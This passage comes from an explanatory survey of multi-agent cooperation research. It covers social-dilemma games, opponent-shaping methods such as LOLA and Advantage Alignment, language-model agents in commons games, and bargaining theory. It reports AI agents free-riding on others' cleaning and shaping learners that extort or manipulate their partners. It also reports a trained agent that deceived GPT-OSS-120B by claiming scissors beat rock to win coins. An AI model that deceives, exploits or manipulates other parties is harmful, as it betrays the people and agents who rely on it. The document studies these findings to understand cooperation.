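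In Clean Up, surprisingly, agents did worse with a common reward than with partial sharing. When everyone gets the same reward, an idle agent earns as much as a hard-working one, and an agent can hardly tell which of its own actions helped. Results at the middle weights varied a lot between training runs, so the best weight may not be exactly 0.5, but the difference between 1780 and 970 is large.

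A dislike of inequality is not always enough either. Guo and colleagues also trained agents to aim for a particular balance between their own reward and the average reward of the others. In Clean Up, agents that aimed for equality earned only 51, while those that aimed for the others to earn about 2.4 times as much as themselves earned 1,060. Players who all earn nothing are equal, so a goal of equality gives them little reason to start cleaning. In the open version of Harvest, fully altruistic agents left so many apples for one another that they earned 255, compared with 420 for agents with a common reward.

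### Does a kinder reward assume the answer?

An agent rewarded for helping others is no longer self-interested in the usual sense. Giving all agents a common reward makes the game a common-interest game, which removes the dilemma before training begins. It is therefore unsurprising that agents trained to value the group's success try to achieve it.

This objection matters less if one organisation owns all the agents. A company with fifty warehouse robots can choose what each robot learns from, but it needs to know which choice works, and the Clean Up results show that this isn't obvious. Some methods don't rely on kindness. In Harvest, a single envious player could protect the orchard by fining the others.

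If the agents have different owners, the objection is much more serious. Suppose five firms each train one agent for Cleanup. Each firm would like the other four to train agents whose rewards include a guilt penalty for not cleaning, while its own agent picks apples. The firms face the same dilemma as their agents, but choose rewards instead of actions. Willis and colleagues treat reward sharing as a contract that the players sign in advance, but someone has to enforce it. The agents of Hughes and colleagues could also see what every other player had earned, which competing firms usually hide from one another.

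These experiments show how much agents would have to care about one another for cooperation to succeed, but not why self-interested owners would build such agents. The self-interest level is still useful because it measures how much a contract or sanction has to change agents' incentives to make them cooperate.

### Meeting an unfamiliar group

An agent that cooperates with its training partners may do badly in a group with different habits. DeepMind researchers released Melting Pot in 2021 to test this. Each of its games has a background population of agents that is kept out of training. Researchers train their own agents in a game, and the test then groups some of them with background agents. In one test of the game Clean Up, the new agents are in the majority and the background agents refuse to clean. In another, a new agent joins a group of background agents that clean readily.

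Melting Pot scores the agents under test by their average reward. An agent can score well by never cleaning if the agents around it clean generously, so a high score in that test shows that the agent adapts well but not that it cooperates. The Cooperative AI Foundation used Melting Pot for a contest with 117 teams.

Training agents for the tests takes a lot of computing time. On the same machine, a billion training steps in Coins, a simple two-player game, took 150 to 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training software, and under 3 hours in SocialJax. Most of the evidence from SocialJax is about agents that play with their training partners, but it also includes Schelling diagrams, which were made by mixing agents trained with a common reward and agents trained selfishly.

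In the open version of Harvest, a single selfish agent greatly reduced what the others earned. The cooperative agents had learned to leave plenty of apples in each patch, and the selfish agent ate them all. When the apples were in two rooms with one entrance each, it took more than one selfish agent to do similar damage, because an agent that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other. The cooperative agents had trained in groups where everyone had a reason to show restraint, so they had never needed to learn how to respond to an agent that overharvested.

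### Keeping cooperation once agents have learned it

Agents may also stop cooperating if they continue to train. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of agents that already cooperated and checked them regularly during further training. They counted cooperation as lost when a pair failed five checks in a row.

They suspected a common feature of reinforcement learners. Many agents have a critic, which predicts future reward to help the agent judge its actions. The critic often shares neural network layers with the part that chooses actions. Correcting the critic's predictions during training also changes these shared layers, which may disturb behaviour that was working well.

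Hao and colleagues multiplied all the rewards by a constant to make the corrections larger without changing the game. A perfectly rational player would behave as before. For example, doubling the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 gives 10, 6 and 2, and the folk-theorem threshold is still (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

The experiments compared ordinary agents with agents whose critic could not alter the shared layers and agents without a critic. The agents played two games. One was a small version of Cleanup. In the other, each agent is better at producing one of two goods, and the pair does best if both specialise and trade. The table shows how many pairs stopped cooperating when the rewards were four times their normal size. Adam is a popular training rule that, unlike plain gradient descent, adjusts the size of its steps automatically.

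| Game and training rule | Ordinary critic | Critic kept out of shared layers | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, Adam | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| Trading, plain gradient descent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small Cleanup, Adam | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small Cleanup, plain gradient descent | 55% | 0% | 0% |

The first and last rows support the suspicion about the critic. In the trading game, half of the ordinary pairs trained with Adam stopped cooperating even with rewards at their normal size. But the critic is not the whole explanation, because in the other two rows, which use a different training rule, either every pair kept cooperating or every pair stopped, whether or not it had a critic.

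Stronger incentives did not clearly protect cooperation either. Hao and colleagues used three versions of the trading game, which all satisfied the folk-theorem condition but by different margins. Across all reward sizes, ordinary agents lost cooperation in 60 of 100 runs in the version with the widest margin and in 45 of 100 in the version with the narrowest. This evidence comes from two small two-player games, and the runs in each game began from very similar policies, but it does show that an equilibrium that is stable for rational players can be unstable for learners.

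### Language-model agents in the same games

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of language-model agents managed a shared resource and often used it up. Early results like this were discouraging because language-model agents can reason about a social dilemma before they have played it, which might let them avoid the mistakes of agents that learn by trial and error.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. In OpenCleanup, agents have to find out which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. In OpenHarvest, an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness. Five copies of one model played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules. They could not communicate, but each kept notes from one trial to the next. Each copy was told that only the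 apples it ate counted, so the test shows how models behave when told to pursue their own score.

The agents learned many of the rules, and almost every model improved after the first trial of OpenCleanup. But cleaning then became concentrated among fewer agents. The researchers measured this concentration with an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. The number is 5 if all five agents clean equally, and 3.2 if one agent does half the work and the others do an eighth each.

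A team in which fewer agents clean may have divided the work sensibly. Teams of Opus 5.5 and of Google's Gemma 4 seem to have done this, because their total cleaning and their earnings both stayed high. Teams of four other models, including GPT-6 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna, cleaned less in later trials and earned less. In one Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples without cleaning, while another cleared 49 squares of waste and ate none. One agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Agents saw only their own rewards, so a free-rider would easily attribute a good result to its own picking.

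Every team in OpenHarvest eventually depleted the orchard. Opus 5.5 kept it alive longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. Restraint explains only part of this lead, because Opus agents also picked 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage and earned 0.84 points per apple, compared with 0.66 for Luna agents. Dividing points by points per apple suggests that an Opus agent ate about 16 apples and a Luna agent between 13 and 14.

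The Opus teams' restraint also weakened with experience. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that holding back would not benefit them because others would take the apples. The others were copies of the same model, and each stopped holding back because it expected the rest to do the same. The experiment also did not meet two conditions of the folk theorem, since the agents knew how many trials there would be and saw only part of what the others did.

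Guo, Fang and colleagues then formed teams of five different models. In OpenCleanup, Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus one, but Opus earned far less than it had among its copies. In OpenHarvest, Opus stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard disappeared as quickly as it did with the weaker models.

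The Schelling diagrams suggest why Opus kept cooperating in OpenCleanup but gave up in OpenHarvest. Guo and colleagues drew them by telling some GPT-6 Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenHarvest, selfish agents earned more than cooperative ones however many of the others cooperated, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator earned more than it would have by defecting with everyone else, because no apples grow without cleaning. That makes the game more like Chicken, where swerving is better than crashing. Opus may therefore have kept cleaning because that was the best choice for itself, so its behaviour is weak evidence of generosity.

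It is still unclear whether reasoning makes language models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on public goods games by Piedrahita and colleagues, describes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as becoming free-riders. In OpenSocialJax, Opus 5.5 and both GPT-6 models all used reasoning, but the Opus teams kept up their cleaning and the GPT-6 teams did not. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with its reasoning switched off and also cleaned less over time. These models differ in many other ways, and there were only three sets of hidden rules per game. A fair test would compare the same model with and without reasoning. The Opus agents' notes suggest that reasoning could either increase or reduce cooperation. The agents waited after working out that apples needed time to regrow, but stopped waiting when they later worked out that rivals would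 eat the apples first.

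## Learning that anticipates the other agent's learning

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, independent learners usually end up defecting, even when they weight future rewards heavily enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium by the folk theorem. One cause is that each learner estimates which small change to its own policy would earn more against the partner's current policy, ignoring how that change would affect what the partner learns.

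Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability *q* in every round. Agent 1 copies agent 2's previous move with probability *r* and otherwise defects, so *r* measures how reliably it returns cooperation. With the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their average payoffs per round are

agent 1: V₁ = 1 + 4*q* − *rq* − *rq*²

agent 2: V₂ = 1 − *q* + 4*rq* − *rq*²

Let *r* and *q* both start at 0.5. If agent 1 cooperates more by raising *r* slightly while agent 2 behaves as before, agent 1's payoff changes at a rate of −*q* − *q*², or −0.75. An independent learner therefore lowers *r*. Agent 2's payoff changes with *q* at a rate of −1 + 4*r* − 2*rq*, or 0.5, so agent 2 is learning to cooperate more. With *q* at 0.5, this rate turns negative once *r* falls below a third, and agent 2 then starts learning to defect. Agent 1's updates cause this reversal but don't take it into account, because they treat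 agent 2's behavior as fixed.

### The extra term in LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, added this cost to the calculation. Their method, LOLA, began the line of research called opponent shaping. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine each agent's policy, and V₁ and V₂ the total reward each agent can expect. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise

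V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the learning step that agent 2 is about to take. If this step is small, the expression is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

The symbol ∇₂ stands for a gradient, a list of the rates at which a quantity changes as each number in θ₂ rises. LOLA assumes that agent 2 is an ordinary learner, which moves in whatever direction raises its own reward:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

Here η is the size of the step. Substituting this and working out how the total changes with θ₁ gives the direction of agent 1's update:

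∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the ordinary learner's update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. The extra term therefore favours policies that lead agent 2 to learn something useful to agent 1. (Foerster and colleagues treated ∇₂V₁ as fixed when they took this last derivative, which removes a third term.)

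In the example, ∇₂V₁ is 4 − *r* − 2*rq*, or 3, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is 4 − 2*q*, also 3. With η at 0.1, the extra term is 0.9, and the total is −0.75 + 0.9 = 0.15. The LOLA agent therefore raises *r*, although it places no value on agent 2's payoff. If η were below about 0.083, it would still lower *r*, because agent 2 would learn too slowly to offset the direct loss from raising it.

### LOLA against ordinary learners

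Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The agents remembered only the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and pairs of ordinary learners −1.98. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) 81% of the time, and ordinary learners 21%.

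These agents could calculate their gradients exactly. When they had to estimate them from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and played tit-for-tat 66% of the time. In another experiment with exact gradients, the researchers also mixed the two kinds of learner:

| | Against an ordinary learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner earns** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent earns** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

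An agent scores higher with LOLA whichever kind of partner it meets. This gives self-interested owners a reason to choose LOLA, even though they have little reason to build agents with kinder rewards. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA, but it scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, lower than plain LOLA would have.

LOLA as described needs the partner's parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues therefore let agents estimate the partner's policy from its moves, and tested this in the Coin Game. Two players, red and blue, collect coins on a small grid. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins of both colours indiscriminately. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had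 access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they estimated each other's policies.

### When both agents try to shape

Two LOLA agents are each wrong about the other, since each assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed the damage this can do with a tandem whose riders face in opposite directions. They apply forces *x* and *y*, and each wants to minimise a loss:

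rider 1: (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x*

rider 2: (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*

The squared term penalises riders who work against each other, and the last term reflects that pedalling forwards is easier. Ordinary learners settle where *x* + *y* = 1, which gives two identical riders a loss of 0 each. A LOLA rider pedals harder because it expects the other to give way. When both riders do this with a step size of 0.1, they settle where *x* + *y* = 4/3, and each has a loss of about 0.44. Letcher and colleagues called this behaviour "arrogant" and proved that LOLA riders do worse at any step size.

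An agent can avoid the problem by predicting its partner's next step without trying to influence it, but agents trained this way mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a method from Letcher and colleagues, moves between the two approaches. It reduces the weight on the shaping term when that term would strongly oppose the safer update, and when learning has almost settled. SOS agents matched LOLA's tit-for-tat play and avoided its losses in the tandem game.

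SOS leaves the mistaken assumption in place. *COLA* (2022) addresses it by looking for a pair of update rules under which each agent correctly predicts the other's step, even though each is shaping the other's learning.

LOLA's behaviour also depends on how an agent stores its policy. Two agents might each cooperate with probability 0.5, but one stores this probability directly, while the other stores a score of 0 that the logistic function converts to 0.5. With the same learning rate, a gradient step moves the second agent's probability only a sixteenth as far, so LOLA will predict different learning from the two agents even though they behave identically. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced a version called POLA that measures a step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour.

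### Longer horizons and extortion

All these methods look ahead only one or a few of the partner's learning steps. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treated the whole course of the partner's learning as a larger game. In its method, M-FOS, each move is the choice of a policy for a complete episode of the original game. The partner learns from that episode, and M-FOS then chooses again. M-FOS is trained to maximize its total reward over many episodes, for example 100, so it can learn by trial and error how its policies affect the partner, without access to the partner's learning rule. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified the design for larger games.

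With so long a horizon, M-FOS learned to extort. William Press and Freeman Dyson had shown in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can tie the two payoffs together so that it always takes the larger share of any gain from cooperation. For example, a player can cooperate with these probabilities, depending on the previous round:

- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after only the partner defected
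- 7/26 after only the player itself defected
- 0 after both defected

With the usual payoffs, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then three times its partner's. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 per round and the extortioner 3.73. An ordinary learner will move towards this outcome because 1.91 is better than the 1 it would get by always defecting.

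Two M-FOS agents that trained together reached cooperative outcomes, but Lu and colleagues had to train them against ordinary learners first and then gradually replace those learners with other M-FOS agents.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explained why this preparation helps. An agent that plays against ordinary learners learns to extort them, which at least leads it away from permanent defection. When two extortioners then meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both become cooperative. Shapers that trained in a mixed group with ordinary learners also learned to cooperate with each other. Shapers that trained only with other shapers never escaped mutual defection, because none of them learned quickly enough for the others to see the effect of their own behaviour.

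This also explains why pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but did badly when they looked many steps ahead. Over a few steps, each agent's prediction stays close to its actual partner, which resists extortion. Over many steps, each agent predicts an ordinary learner that would eventually give in, so both hold out and neither gives in.

Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, gives the agent a memory that spans many episodes. Ordinary learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel, so one action can affect the partner's later behaviour in every game of the batch. COALA-PG credits the action with all these later effects. It does not need the partner's parameters or LOLA's second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. In a mixed group playing the prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another, while the same neural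 network trained with the M-FOS rule learned to defect. In a two-player version of Cleanup, COALA-PG agents also shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less.

### Shaping at lower cost

The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to get a similar effect with much less computation, building on an earlier method, *LOQA* (2024).

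They used a quantity that many learning algorithms already calculate. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would expect on average in that situation. An ordinary learner makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. In Advantage Alignment, agent 1 replaces its advantage A₁ at time *t* with

A₁(*t*) + βδ × [Σ δᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(*k*)] × A₂(*t*)

The sum covers all earlier times *k*, δ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket measures how well things have recently gone for agent 1, and the resulting behavior resembles tit-for-tat. Suppose that if agent 1 cooperates now, it would lose a point and agent 2 would gain one, and that βδ is 1. If the bracket is 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and agent 1 learns to cooperate in such situations. If the bracket is −2, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and it learns to defect.

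Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from one, whereas LOLA can. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not help agents that have already reached it.

The largest test of any of these methods was a seven-player version of Harvest from Melting Pot, in which the agents saw only the pixels around them. In some test games, five trained agents shared the orchard with two that overharvested. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agent averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the next best method. Its score came from the best of ten training runs, as the Melting Pot contest rules allow, so a typical run probably did worse.

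### Language models

Language models learn from human writing and usually start out fairly cooperative. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes this tendency. When they trained open models from several families in three two-player dilemmas, every model became greedy.

In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, the players repeatedly divide a pile of coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, and each then proposes how many coins to take. The pair does best if both tell the truth and the winner takes everything, since the players win equally often on average. Ordinary learners told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

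Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximise the pair's combined reward, and separately trained it with Advantage Alignment. The table shows the average reward per round.

| Training | With itself | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined reward | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The agents trained on the combined reward cooperated almost perfectly with copies of themselves but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned somewhat less joint reward but were much harder to exploit. A new agent trained only to beat a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy would have given it a higher reward. A new agent trained against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which was running with little reasoning, learned to exploit it instead. The new agent sometimes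 told the larger model that scissors beat rock, and the larger model gave up coins as a result.

The method failed in two of the eight training runs, which ended in greedy behavior, and in all three runs with another model, Olmo 3, which broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires the other agent's advantage estimates, which rival companies would have to share, although the finished agent does not need them.

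### Learning about a partner during a game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, asked whether agents could learn to cooperate without any special shaping rule. A sequence model, the type of network behind language models, can adapt to a partner during a game by using the history in its context window, without changing its parameters. Weis and colleagues reasoned that such an agent is an ordinary learner within each game, which makes it open to extortion, and that slower training between games could teach it to extort others.

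Researchers trained small sequence models on prisoner's dilemma games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed players, whose probabilities of cooperating after each outcome were set at random. The agents did not know which kind of partner they had. They learned to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms, but learned to defect if the researchers identified their partner or removed the fixed players from training.

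Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation in stages. An agent trained only against fixed players learned to work out its partner's strategy within a game and respond to it. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two extortioners trained together, both became more cooperative.

Weis and colleagues see this as a practical route to cooperation because language models already adapt within a context window and train on varied material. The results of Piche and colleagues suggest that ordinary variety may not be enough. Without the shaping term, their language models became greedy even when they trained against many earlier versions of themselves. But those partners all came from one model and were probably much less varied than random fixed players. Nobody has yet reported training language models with ordinary reinforcement learning against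 a wide mixture of partners, which would settle the question.

These experiments are still far from the settings in which many agents with different owners interact. Weis and colleagues used one two-player game with two moves. Apart from the seven-player Harvest, nearly all the evidence for shaping comes from pairs of agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment to investment decisions, using a formula that adds a shaping term for every other agent. But in a large group, each agent has less influence on what any other learns, and may not be able to tell which agents changed their behaviour in response to its own.

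### Cooperation or manipulation?

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* defines shaping as acting to manipulate another player's learning. Whether this harms the other player depends on what it would have earned without shaping. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) make this comparison directly in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. They trained pairs of small language models, based on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, to play repeated games. In some pairs, one model was a shaper, which was given a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, while its partner updated after each one.

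| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, the shaper led its partner to the better equilibrium, and both earned three times as much as before. In Chicken, the shaper went straight until the partner learned to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep the partner cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself. The partner ended up with less than the 1 it could have earned by defecting, so it was worse off than under the extortion that Press and Dyson described. By then, the partner had probably almost stopped trying defection.

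The same training method therefore produced leadership or exploitation, depending on the game. Shaping solves the equilibrium selection problem when the shaper's best outcome is also good for its partner. Otherwise, the partner's main protection is its ability to retaliate. Even Advantage Alignment agents, which cooperate with one another, exploited partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 in Trust-and-Split while those partners earned 37.1.

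The argument for shaping is that the alternative is often mutual defection. LOLA's partners earned −1.54 instead of −1.99, and even a partner facing the extortioner above gets 1.91 instead of 1. But the most cooperative results occur when both agents can shape, and the shaping agents in Meulemans and colleagues' mixed groups kept extorting ordinary learners while cooperating with each other. If only some owners can afford shaping agents, everyone else's agents will give in to extortion.

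Lu and colleagues note that a partner could in principle resist by recognising that the extortioner can change its policy too. In the example above, a partner that defects until the terms improve loses 0.91 points per round, while the extortioner loses 2.73. If the extortioner is still learning, it has the stronger reason to back down.

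## Bargaining over how to divide the gains

A player who holds out against an extortioner gives up points now in the hope of better terms later. Both players know that they would earn more by cooperating than by both defecting, and they disagree only about how to share the gain. This is a bargaining problem. It consists of the deals the parties could make, what each deal is worth to each party, and a disagreement point, which is what each party receives if they make no deal.

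Suppose two companies can earn $100 by pooling their data. If neither could earn anything from its data alone, both would gain from any split that gives each something. But if one could sell its data elsewhere for $40, it would refuse any share below $40, so the companies would be bargaining over the remaining $60. A company can therefore improve its position by finding a better alternative, or by threatening to make the other's alternative worse.

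### The argument for always settling

Conflict is usually wasteful. Strikes cost wages and profits, and lawsuits cost legal fees. Parties who foresee the waste should be able to agree on roughly the result they expect from a fight, and keep what they would have lost by fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated this with two states that can either divide $100 peacefully or fight over it. Fighting costs each state $20, and each has a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, and both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability *p*, and the costs of fighting are *a* for state A and *b* for state B, as fractions of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share is between

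*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of fighting, so a deal is possible whenever fighting costs anything. If one state is much stronger, the range moves in its favour but does not shrink.

The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the parties can divide the prize finely. It means that to explain a war, we have to explain why the two sides missed deals that both would have preferred. It isn't enough to say that both expected to gain from fighting.

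### What gets in the way

Both sides may be too optimistic. If each state is certain of victory, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. But rational states would notice that they can't both be right, and could compare what they know until they agreed on the odds of victory. Fearon therefore argued that private information leads to war only if the parties also have a reason to hide or misstate it.

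Two sides can end up fighting even when a deal would leave both better off, because one doesn't know the other's cost of fighting. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a fight. Fighting would cost A $20 and B either $5 or $45, with equal probability, but only B knows its own cost. B therefore expects to gain $45 from a fight if its cost is low and $5 if its cost is high. If A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer slightly above $45, B always accepts and A keeps about $55. If A offers slightly above $5, A keeps about $95 when B accepts but gets only $30 on average when B fights. The low offer is worth about $62.50 to A on average, so A makes it, even though it leads to a fight half the time.

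Asking B about its costs would not help, because B would claim they were low even if they were high. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew Russia had a reason to say this even if it was bluffing. A state can be more convincing if it does something a bluffer would not do, such as mobilising its troops. But mobilisation is convincing partly because it is dangerous, so it may start the war the state hoped to avoid.

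Parties with no secrets may still fail to settle if they cannot rely on each other's promises. Suppose two states share an income of $100 a year for two years. A war costs each side $20 and gives the winner all the income from then on. The older power would win with probability 0.9 this year, but only 0.1 next year. Its options are

fight now: 0.9 × 200 − 20 = $160

settle now: at most 100 + 30 = $130

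The older power attacks now because it can expect no more than $30 next year, when the rising power could get $70 by fighting. Both states would be better off if the rising power gave up all of this year's income and $70 of next year's, but by next year it would have no reason to keep a promise to do so.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power like this one explain several kinds of war. If the older power's chance of winning fell only to 0.6, it could expect up to $80 next year and would have no reason to attack. Powell also doubted that private information can explain long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side knows a lot about the other. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

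Fearon's remaining explanation is that the stakes can't be divided. Clifton set this aside because the parties could, for example, draw lots for a territory. Fearon also thought indivisibility was rarely the real obstacle, since parties can take turns or pay compensation, and Mafia families apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell counted indivisibility as another commitment problem, because drawing lots only works if the loser accepts the result.

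### Two fair standards and no deal

Fearon's argument shows that acceptable deals exist, but not which one to choose. The parties may fail to agree on a deal even if they have no secrets, keep their promises and want to be fair. Suppose two agents can carry out one of two joint projects and get nothing unless they agree on which one.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total | Product | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
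| Project A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 | 3 |
| Project B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Project A has the higher total and the higher Nash product, which multiplies the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. John Nash proposed this measure in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Project B is more equal and gives more to the worse-off agent. If agent 1 insists on the highest total and agent 2 insists on equality, they get nothing, which leaves both worse off than either project would.

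There are reasonable arguments for each standard. If the payoffs measure satisfaction, there may be no common unit in which to compare them. Suppose we measure agent 2's payoffs in units a third as large, so that the projects are worth (9, 9) and (5, 15). Project B now has the higher total and project A the higher minimum, which reverses both earlier results. The Nash product is still higher for project A, by 81 to 75, but it depends on what the agents could get without a deal. If agent 2 could earn 1 alone, in the original units, the products would be 9 × 2 = 18 for project A and 5 × 4 = 20 for project B, so project B would be chosen. Some people will object that this rewards agent 2 for having a better alternative.

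If the payoffs are money, the agents can choose project A, and agent 1 can pay agent 2 $3, so that each gets $6. This is better for both than project B and gives the highest total. This works only if agent 2 can rely on agent 1 to pay. Computer scientists are also studying how language models could find such alternatives. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 summer school, Nisarg Shah discussed using language models to write new proposals that reconcile people's preferences, instead of choosing from a fixed list.

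### Agents with different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens when developers train agents separately to follow different standards. It considered only impartial standards, which give the same answer if the players swap places. These standards can rule out some deals. For example, no reasonable impartial standard favours payoffs of (1, 11) over (15, 10). All of the reasonable ones allow a fair coin toss between (9, 3) and (3, 9), but they can give different answers when the game is not symmetric, as in the example of the two projects.

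The researchers tested LOLA, an opponent-shaping method, and a version of tit-for-tat that aims for the best result by a chosen standard and punishes partners that defect. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. They did worse in a repeated game where the players earn (4, 1) if both choose one option, (2, 2) if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. LOLA agents from different runs had settled on different options, so they often failed to coordinate when paired. Across the bargaining games, pairing agents from separate runs lowered scores slightly when the agents had the same standard and sharply when they had different ones.

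Agents may also mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating. In a new version of the Coin Game, two players must work together to collect some of the coins, and one player benefits more from these. If the player who benefits less is concerned with equality, it expects the other to let it take some extra coins alone. The tit-for-tat agents treated some of these moves as defection and punished them.

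Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. If its partner seemed to follow a different standard, the agent picked again at random from its own list. It punished only behaviour it still judged to be defection. In the simpler bargaining game, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had no standard in common.

However, a flexible agent ends up following the standard of any partner that refuses to change. The owners of the agents therefore have to decide how flexible to make them. Suppose the owners in the project example can choose either a rigid agent, which insists on the project its owner prefers, or a flexible one. Two flexible agents switch at random until they match, so they are equally likely to end up with either project. If we ignore the time lost in switching, the average payoffs are

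| | Agent 2 flexible | Agent 2 rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 flexible** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |
| **Agent 1 rigid** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each owner prefers a rigid agent if the other's is flexible, but both lose everything if both agents are rigid. Flexibility makes a deal more likely, but the owners still have to settle who gives way.

### A buyer and a seller with private values

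Unlike the agents in these experiments, buyers and sellers usually don't know each other's payoffs, and this causes losses even if they agree on what would be fair. Suppose an object is worth *s* to its owner and *b* to a possible buyer. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. Trade creates a gain of *b* − *s* whenever *b* is greater than *s*.

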